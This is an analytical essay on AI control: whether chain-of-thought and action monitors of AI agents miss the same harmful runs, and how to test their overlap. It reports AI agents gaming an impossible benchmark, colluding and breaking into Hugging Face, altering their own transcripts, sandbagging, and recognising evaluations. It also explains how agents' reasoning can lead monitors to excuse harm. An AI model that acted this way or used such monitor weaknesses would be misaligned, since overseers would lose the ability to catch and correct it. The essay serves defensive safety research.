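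A simulated job market in the same paper is closer to a pair of monitors where either one can raise the alarm. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter, so an applicant needed only one firm's approval to get an interview. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview, but with language models doing the ranking, about 20% received none. The firms' decisions were clearly far from independent, though some of the agreement may be correct, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

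More recent models can make the same mistakes even more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. In an exam, that doesn't help much because nobody knows which model to believe. A monitoring system can act on a single alarm, so it can benefit from one correct model among many if it can tolerate the false alarms. All 15 models failed on the other 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on only about 0.003%.

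*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had already reported that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. As with mislabelled cheats, mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this overlap.

### Whether a different company's model would help

One precaution is to run the two monitors on models from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated how much several characteristics of a pair of models affect how often they agree when both are wrong. The last row is the sum of their estimates for a pair in which each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

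| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same underlying architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, choosing two models from different companies instead of the same one would reduce agreement by about two points, while replacing two average models with two strong ones would raise it by more than 13. Models with no known connection can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

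According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every answer, which is more informative than its final choice alone. They also studied how similarity affects oversight, including how model judges tend to favour models like themselves.

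Monitors whose mistakes are more similar can still make fewer joint mistakes. Suppose two older monitors each miss 40% of harmful runs and both miss the same 20%, while two newer ones each miss 10% and both miss the same 6%. The newer pair's joint miss rate is six times what independence would predict, compared with 1.25 times for the older pair, but the newer pair still lets through far fewer harmful runs. An overseer should prefer the newer pair but shouldn't estimate its joint miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

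Using a second company's model still protects against some shared failures, such as when one provider changes its model without announcing it. A safeguard that isn't a language model might differ more in its mistakes, as the fixed pattern-matching rules did in Yang's test of action gates.

### Reasoning that leads a monitor to excuse an action

All of these studies gave the models the same questions. A CoT-only monitor and an action-only monitor read different text, so they might make different mistakes even if they run on the same model. Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents includes a direct test of how much the text matters.

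The monitor that would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident consisted of a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and a second-stage filter. Given the full transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The language model and the actions were the same both times, so the reasoning had led the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have flagged.

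By contrast, the monitor flagged the incident involving an internal research model, but Anthropic believes the monitor would probably have missed it if the agent had not noticed and described the harm in its reasoning. The actions alone may not have made the harm clear. The table also includes the classifier from Anthropic's coding products, which judges each proposed action before it runs.

| Agent in the incident | Actions flagged by the monitor that read everything | Same monitor without the reasoning | Actions blocked by the coding classifier |
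|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% | Not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | Enough to flag the incident | Probably too few to flag it | 7% |

The two safeguards missed different incidents. The monitor that read everything missed the incident involving Mythos 5, and the coding classifier mostly failed on the one involving the research model, so together they would have caught all three. Anthropic suggests that the classifier did badly because the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block intended exercise activity.

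An ideal monitor would never do worse with more information, so the fall from 50% to 1% reflects how this monitor used the reasoning. A statement such as "this is only a simulation" should lower a monitor's estimate of the chance of harm only to the extent that it is more common in harmless runs than in harmful ones. Suppose the actions alone indicate an even chance of harm, and the statement appears in 80% of harmless runs and 60% of harmful ones. The statement should then lower the chance of harm to 43%. A monitor that underestimates the share of harmful runs containing the statement as 5% will lower it to 6% and probably let the run pass.

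A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can therefore adopt a mistake it would not have made by itself. Anthropic found a similar effect when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context, including the agent's reasoning. These copies were much more likely than the agent in the incident to recognise signs that the system was real.

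People can make this mistake too. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. If a monitor's alarms go to a person for a final decision, the same paragraph of reasoning may therefore mislead both the monitor and the person.

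Other experiments suggest that frontier models may more easily persuade a monitor to approve a forbidden action when the monitor can read their reasoning. But a model doesn't have to intend to persuade the monitor, since honest but biased reasoning would have affected Anthropic's monitor in the same way.

### One monitor that reads everything, or several that read less

One study directly compared action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors on three sets of tasks (personal assistance, programming and machine learning). In some runs, the agent had a side task as well as its main task, and the monitor had to tell these runs from ordinary ones. The study also tested a two-stage method called extract-and-evaluate. One model reads the whole transcript and selects suspicious excerpts, then a second model gives the suspicion score after seeing only those excerpts and a description of the main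 task.

Extract-and-evaluate did best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and task setting, and the full-context monitor did best in the other one. The action-only monitor did worst in five. Access to the reasoning clearly helped, but giving one model everything at once was usually not the best way to use it.

In the programming tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor and a false-positive rate of 1%, extract-and-evaluate caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best alternative. With the larger GPT-4.1 in the second stage, the advantage grew to 31.5 points, though part of that increase presumably came from the stronger model. Using the larger model there still took fairly little compute, because the second stage processes much less text than the first.

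In the transcripts, agents were often open about their side tasks, sometimes quoting them word for word. This led monitors to treat the side task as something the user had asked for, even though the monitors also had the user's full instructions. A model that saw only a few excerpts was usually better at detecting that the instructions and the behaviour didn't match.

However, the second stage's chance of catching harm depends on the first. On the personal-assistance tasks, the first model often classified the side task as harmless and failed to select the most suspicious passages, so they never reached the second model. Running an action-only monitor and a CoT-only monitor side by side avoids this dependence, because neither monitor's input depends on the other's output.

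The comparison used fairly short transcripts (about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens), and most of the agents were versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The problem may not fade as monitors improve. Extract-and-evaluate had a smaller advantage over full-context monitoring with the stronger monitor model, but in Anthropic's result, Mythos 5's reasoning still misled Opus 4.8, which is much more capable than the monitors in the comparison.

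One alternative in the programming test was Arnav and colleagues' hybrid monitor, which scores the reasoning and the actions separately and averages the two scores. Separate scoring keeps reassuring reasoning from changing how the monitor reads the actions, but a low reasoning score can still cancel an alarm that the actions would have raised. If the actions score 0.9 and the reasoning scores 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.6. Raising the alarm when either score is above the threshold would catch that run.

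That rule increases false positives. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them harmful, and the two separate monitors raise false alarms independently of each other. The numbers of harmful runs caught below are invented.

| Arrangement | False-positive rate | Harmful runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-context monitor | 5% | 80 | 495 |
| Two separate monitors, either of which can raise the alarm | 5% each | 84 | 965 |
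| The same two monitors with stricter thresholds | 2.5% each | 74 | 489 |

When every monitor uses the same threshold rule, the separate pair catches four more harmful runs a day than the full-context monitor but produces 470 more false alarms, nearly 120 for each additional catch. When both produce roughly the same number of false alarms, the pair catches six fewer harmful runs. The pair would compare better if the full-context monitor often excused bad actions, or if the narrower monitors lost little recall under stricter thresholds.

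Running both narrower monitors on the same language model may reduce the number of false alarms, because a model that flags a harmless run when reading one text may also flag it when reading the other. If the false alarms overlapped completely, the pair in the second row would produce 495 rather than 965. But the monitors' misses could overlap for the same reason. If a second monitor adds surprisingly few false alarms, it may also catch few of the harmful runs that the first one misses.

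An overseer can also keep the full-context monitor and add an action-only reading by the same model. In Anthropic's incidents, the reading that worked was full-context for the research model and action-only for Mythos 5. Together, the two readings would have caught every incident in the table, even though both came from Opus 4.8. This combination keeps evidence that appears only when the monitor sees reasoning and actions together, and adds a check that the reasoning can't influence.

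### Neither monitor helps when monitoring is off

Everything so far assumes that the monitors are running. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI's monitoring was not running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. Many looked for ways to get passing scores on the impossible tasks. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, in which about 700 agents took part. The investigators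 believe the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current CoT monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry points out that the incident therefore doesn't show that monitoring failed, since it was not in use.

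OpenAI's estimate fits the timeline, because the agents began exchanging messages more than two days before the attack. But the company was judging a later version of its own system on an incident it already knew about. An alert is also useful only if someone responds in time. Davies and Bearman add that this safeguard would work only while the agents' reasoning remained monitorable.

The incident is therefore little evidence about the recall of OpenAI's monitor, but it does show that good recall doesn't help when the monitor is off. OpenAI's internal monitoring reads both reasoning and tool use, so leaving it off removed both kinds of evidence.

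If neither monitor reads certain harmful runs, their misses are dependent even if their judgements are unrelated. Suppose both monitors read the same 90% of harmful runs, and of those the action-only monitor misses 20% and the CoT-only monitor independently misses 10%. Both will also miss the 10% of harmful runs that neither reads.

| Runs that go unread | Action-only misses | CoT-only misses | Both miss |
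|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| A separate tenth for each monitor, chosen independently | 28% | 19% | 5.3% |
| The same tenth for both | 28% | 19% | 11.8% |

In the last row, the joint miss rate would still be 10% even if both monitors caught everything in the transcripts they read. A test using only transcripts that the monitors read would show a joint miss rate of 2% and no correlation, so improving that kind of test can't reveal the problem.

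Gaps in monitoring may also occur where harm is most likely. Anthropic's four incidents, like OpenAI's, occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers or its coding classifier in such tests because they would flag too much permitted activity. False alarms can lead a company to switch off several safeguards in the same risky setting. If monitoring covered 95% of all runs but half of the harmful runs occurred in the remaining 5%, both monitors would miss at least half of the harmful runs.

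Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) examines how much of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitored, and it reports weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated that claim. Anthropic's offline monitoring now covers nearly all of its internal use of agents.

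### Two monitors reading one log

The two monitors usually depend on the same recording system. If the shop's log is missing the line in which the agent edits the program, the action-only monitor can no longer detect the special case, but the CoT-only monitor can still read the plan to add it. If the log is missing the whole step, including the reasoning before it, neither monitor can detect the special case. Replacing one of them with a better language model, or with one from another company, would not recover the missing step.

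In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure.

A later investigation can suffer from the same dependence. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from their data. However, they also had the messages that the agents under investigation had left for one another, which could reveal activity that a particular transcript did not.

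The dependence remains if another organisation reviews the same record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't easily discover an incident that the company has overlooked. For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has agreed to wider access, which lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees.

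## What must be shown before the two monitors are counted as separate protection?

A safety argument can use both monitors without assuming that their errors are independent. The overlap between their errors matters when someone multiplies the two miss rates or relies on one monitor to compensate if the other weakens.

### How developers and evaluators rely on the two monitors

OpenAI mostly avoids this question. It treats a model's alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main way to prevent harm, and monitoring as a source of visibility and an added layer of protection. The production monitor for GPT-6 Astra is a full-context monitor, so OpenAI can measure its recall directly, without knowing how the errors of two narrower monitors overlap. OpenAI's account of Astra's monitorability gives separate scores for those narrower monitors but doesn't discuss whether they miss the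 same runs. OpenAI has said it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

Alignment and monitoring are not fully separate layers either, because OpenAI judges alignment partly by how many flags a monitor raises. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI cautioned that a monitor's success with overt problems does not rule out subtler ones. Its monitor scored perfectly on a sabotage test, but the company called that test "unrealistically easy".

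Google DeepMind also puts alignment first. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare the company's approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. Trusted AI systems review an agent's reasoning, actions and plans, and the company tracks coverage (the share of traffic monitored), recall and response time. Its detection plan changes as models get better at evading detection. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* lists the plan's four levels: CoT monitoring, robust monitors, action monitoring and activation monitoring.

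This makes action monitoring partly a fallback for when reasoning is less revealing. Coverage, recall and response time would not show whether it catches the runs that the CoT monitor no longer catches.

UK AISI comes closest to asking for independence. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. In Taylor's summary, the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal, while action-only monitoring provides a minimum level of protection that is not sufficient on its own. Action-only monitoring works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about whether it would be enough to prevent harm if developers added safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions.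 The protection it provides can also weaken, since some recent models have become better at acting without raising an alarm.

The May report recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training. AISI wants these held-out signals to be independent of the ones used in training, meaning they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. This is the strictest of the four meanings of independence, and AISI presents it as a goal, not as something developers have already achieved. Taylor's personal list of research priorities includes finding out which monitoring methods are correlated and likely to share failures.

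METR's *June 2026 progress report* concluded that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which did not include Astra. That could be true whether or not the monitors' errors overlap. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a formal model of the risk from misalignment, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the same report also covers reasoning exposed to grading pressure and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anyone who counted the two monitors as separate barriers would have to allow for both problems, because grading can weaken the CoT monitor and a gap in coverage removes both monitors.

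### A safety case built on written reasoning

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one that joins two claims:

1. The model can't carry out the dangerous act without written reasoning.
2. If the model reasons in writing about the act, the CoT monitor will catch it.

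The argument depends on the model being unable to do the dangerous reasoning unnoticed. Its CoT can otherwise be unfaithful. For example, the model can fill it with irrelevant text or work out harmless things silently.

Both claims are hard to test. For claim 1, testers will overestimate what the model can do without CoT if they let it reason in its answer instead, and underestimate it if they fail to draw out the model's full ability. For claim 2, Schulz argues that testers should give the model every kind of help with evasion that a prompt could provide, because a widely used model will probably come across such help anyway.

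Schulz's case has no role for an action monitor. It leaves harms that need no monitorable reasoning to a separate safety case, which an action-only monitor could support. The CoT monitor would then cover harms that need such reasoning, and the action monitor would cover the rest. This division doesn't require independent errors, but each monitor has to work well on its own part. For example, if each monitor misses 5% of the harmful runs assigned to it, at most 5% of all harmful runs escape both.

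Claims 1 and 2 share a weakness. A model that sandbagged its tests could appear both unable to do harm without reasoning and unable to hide its reasoning. Schulz discusses sandbagging as a threat to both kinds of test. A model's willingness to sandbag would then defeat both halves of the argument, even if the tests had nothing else in common.

### What the disclosure audit covers

In the November 2026 version of their audit, Davies and Bearman treat CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose an indicator for each. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same marks.

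| Condition | Indicator | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| The CoT exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Outside access to the CoT and to details of the model's architecture | Partial |
| People can read the CoT | Naturalness, scored from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The CoT is faithful | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Partial |
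| The CoT adds value over the actions | Uplift | Full |

A partial mark usually means that a company covers only one domain or method, publishes the result outside its system cards, or gives summaries instead of raw data.

Davies and Bearman's full marks for uplift seem generous, since they ask for a CoT-only monitor and Anthropic's comparison of monitors with and without the reasoning doesn't need one. They also give uplift only two points out of five for how easily outsiders could verify it. Even official testers can have trouble getting the necessary text. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from some long runs.

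Even complete uplift figures would show only whether reading the reasoning helps a monitor that already reads the actions. The two hypothetical developers below each tested 100 harmful runs.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only monitor misses | 40 | 10 |
| CoT-only monitor misses | 10 | 40 |
| Full-context monitor misses | 10 | 10 |
| Uplift | 30 points | 0 points |
| Both narrower monitors miss | 10 | 4 |
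| Both would miss, if independent | 4 | 4 |

Developer A reports a large uplift even though its monitors' misses overlap as much as possible. Developer B's monitors have independent misses, but it reports no uplift because its full-context monitor makes poor use of the reasoning. A change in uplift is also ambiguous because, as Davies and Bearman point out, uplift can shrink when the reasoning becomes less useful or when action-only monitoring improves.

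They chose their indicators from 21 candidates, none of which measures how often two monitors miss the same harmful run.

### A test that would be sufficient

To justify counting the monitors separately, a developer could do the following.

1. Collect harmful and harmless runs, and label them without using either monitor. In its sabotage test, OpenAI used software to check whether the agent had completed the sabotage.
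2. Set each monitor's threshold on separate harmless runs, before scoring the harmful ones.
3. Have the CoT-only and action-only monitors score every run separately, so that neither score can influence the other.
4. Publish how many harmful runs both monitors caught, only the CoT-only monitor caught, only the action-only monitor caught, and both missed. Publish the corresponding table of false alarms.
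5. Give the same counts for overt and subtle harms, with and without concealment. People who haven't seen the monitors' scores should decide which runs are subtle.
6. Score the same runs again with different monitor models, including a pair from two companies.

The last step helps explain any overlap. If the overlap shrinks when the two monitors run on different language models, the monitors were probably making the same errors of judgement. If it doesn't, evidence may be missing from the runs or successfully concealed, although models from different companies can also share mistakes. Rescoring a run also takes far fewer resources than creating a new one.

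Some of the data may already exist, both at OpenAI and elsewhere. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, an action-only monitor and a CoT-only monitor reviewed the same transcripts, so the researchers should be able to use their stored scores to count the cases both monitors missed.

### How many harmful runs the test needs

Suppose the separate miss rates are 20% and 10%, so that independence predicts a joint miss rate of 2%, and the developer wants to detect a true rate of 5%. A standard approximation for the number of runs is

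n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.02 and p₁ is 0.05. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false result in either direction when the true rate is 2%. The constant 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing when the true rate is 5%. The formula becomes

n = (0.274 + 0.183)² / 0.03² ≈ 230.

With 230 runs, the developer would expect about five joint misses at a rate of 2% and 11 or 12 at a rate of 5%. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when the counts are this small, and an exact calculation gives about 270 runs. Both figures assume the predicted 2% is known, but the developer would have to estimate it from the two monitors' measured miss rates.

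The calculation also assumes independence by default, since the test starts from a rate of 2% and looks for evidence against it. A safety argument should arguably start from 5% and require evidence that the rate is lower. Swapping p₀ and p₁ in the formula raises the number of runs required to about 330.

Repeated attempts at the same task give less information than the same number of unrelated runs. OpenAI's sandbagging test on programming used 50 tasks with three samples of each. If joint misses on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 150 samples give as much information as 75 unrelated runs. A test with 230 runs drawn from a few dozen tasks could therefore be much too small.

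### Why one overall table can mislead

A test can be large enough overall but still include too few runs in which the agent conceals the harm. For example, a hypothetical test of 1,000 harmful runs might include only ten such runs.

| | Runs | Action-only misses | CoT-only misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Other | 990 | 191 | 91 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 26 |

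If the monitors were independent, we would expect 20 joint misses overall, and chance could easily explain the other six. A developer who published only the last row might conclude that the monitors were close to independent. But if a later model concealed half of its harmful acts, and the miss rates within each group stayed the same, about 41% of its harmful runs would get past both monitors.

Collecting more incidents from ordinary use may not help. Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events did not involve adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood its instructions or was too eager to achieve the user's goal. A table built from such events would mainly show how the monitors handle mistakes that the agent wasn't trying to hide.

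Developers therefore need to create enough concealed cases on purpose. Detecting a large failure doesn't take many, since about 20 unrelated concealed runs are enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 20% from one of 50%, with the same error rates as before. Showing that concealment fools both monitors only 2% of the time is much harder than finding that it fools them half the time.

Making the test cases realistic is harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations. A table of test results can therefore reveal failures that the monitors share, but it is weaker evidence that they share none in deployment.

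### What to assume without the table

If the overlap between the monitors' misses is unknown, the cautious assumption is that it is as large as their separate miss rates allow. For monitors that miss 20% and 10% of harmful runs, the assumed joint miss rate is then 10%, not the 2% expected if the misses were independent. The weaker monitor adds nothing to the assumed protection, but the company should still run it because it may well catch runs that the better one misses.

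A breakdown by type of harm can justify a lower figure without any assumption of independence. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of harmful runs, and the two monitors miss shares aₖ and cₖ of that kind, then

joint miss rate ≤ Σ wₖ × min(aₖ, cₖ).

In the earlier example of overt and subtle false repairs, this limit is 12.5%, whereas a company that knew only the overall miss rates would have to assume 30%. The breakdown by threat that Davies and Bearman request would therefore let a company claim some credit for complementary monitors before it measured their overlap.

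This limit depends on the mix of harms, which may change after deployment. If subtle harms are also the most dangerous, the argument should use the limit for those harms alone, which is 20% in that example. It should also use the upper end of each miss rate's confidence interval, and any harmful run that neither monitor reads counts as a joint miss.

If the model can leave its intent out of its reasoning, and the harm needs little reasoning, the developer should assume that the CoT monitor provides no protection. The argument for safety then depends on how well the action-only monitor catches inconspicuous actions. For sandbagging, the actions also reveal little, so the developer can't rely much on either monitor and needs other evidence that the model is showing its full ability.

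Alternatively, a developer can treat a full-context monitor as a single barrier and measure its recall. This avoids the overlap problem, but the measurement has to cover every step from the harmful act to the response, because an alarm doesn't prevent harm if a later filter discards it or nobody responds in time.

Whichever approach developers choose, the result holds only for a limited time. AISI's May report recommends that they state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. For the two monitors, developers should therefore remeasure the overlap whenever the agent or either monitor changes. They should also state which decision depends on the argument. *DeepMind safety case review* found it unclear whether a Google DeepMind safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5.

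### Would a model's activations be a more independent source?

A model's activations are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to monitor them is with a linear probe. Researchers record activations from examples that they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a set of weights w that separates the two groups. For new activations h, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

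where b is a constant, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Researchers call this a white-box method because it examines the inside of the model.

A probe's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes. It could still work when a model acts without written reasoning, or when the model can control its reasoning. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind compares activation monitoring to using brain scans to read a person's emotions or thoughts. A linear probe also isn't a language model, so it might not make the same errors of judgement as the two text monitors.

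Some practical evidence supports it. Shah and Farquhar report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind helped put probes into production to detect misuse of Gemini. Taylor thinks white-box methods or other audits can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have given a model, provided the model is aware of the goal.

Neither result shows that a probe could catch an agent hiding harm during ordinary work. A misuse probe looks for harmful requests from users, which the model has no particular reason to disguise. Auditors look for lasting goals before deployment and have more time than a monitor has for each run. AISI's May report describes white-box methods as a promising backstop but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team had mostly negative results when it tried to apply sparse autoencoders, which break activations down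 into simpler features, and moved most of its effort to other methods.

Deception is especially hard to test for. To measure a probe's recall, researchers need runs in which they know the model was deceiving someone, and those runs are least likely to include the most successful deception. Shah and Farquhar think evaluations that can withstand a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem very intractable to develop.

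A probe can also share the text monitors' weaknesses. If developers use those monitors' verdicts to label its training examples, the probe may learn to treat runs that both monitors miss as harmless. If developers train the agent to avoid triggering the probe, the agent may learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect. Further training can also change how a model represents concepts, and Taylor wants researchers to measure whether this makes white-box methods less effective.

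Even a perfect probe for deception would leave some common causes in place. The shop's agent that sincerely believed in its rounding rule wasn't deceiving anyone, so the probe would have nothing to detect. The probe would also miss any run in which the monitoring system was switched off or failed to record the activations.

A probe is valuable as a third monitor to the extent that it catches runs both text monitors miss. In the earlier example with 10,000 harmful runs, both monitors missed about 495, of which 405 were concealed. A probe that caught 40% of those concealed runs and nothing else would leave about 333 missed runs. A probe that caught 90% of the other joint misses but no concealed ones would leave about 414, though it would probably score far better in a test made up mostly of ordinary harms.

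Activations are therefore a plausible extra source of evidence against concealment, but developers have not yet shown that this evidence is independent. They could test this by running an activation probe on the same labelled runs as the CoT-only and action-only monitors, and reporting how many runs it catches that both monitors missed, at an acceptable false-positive rate.
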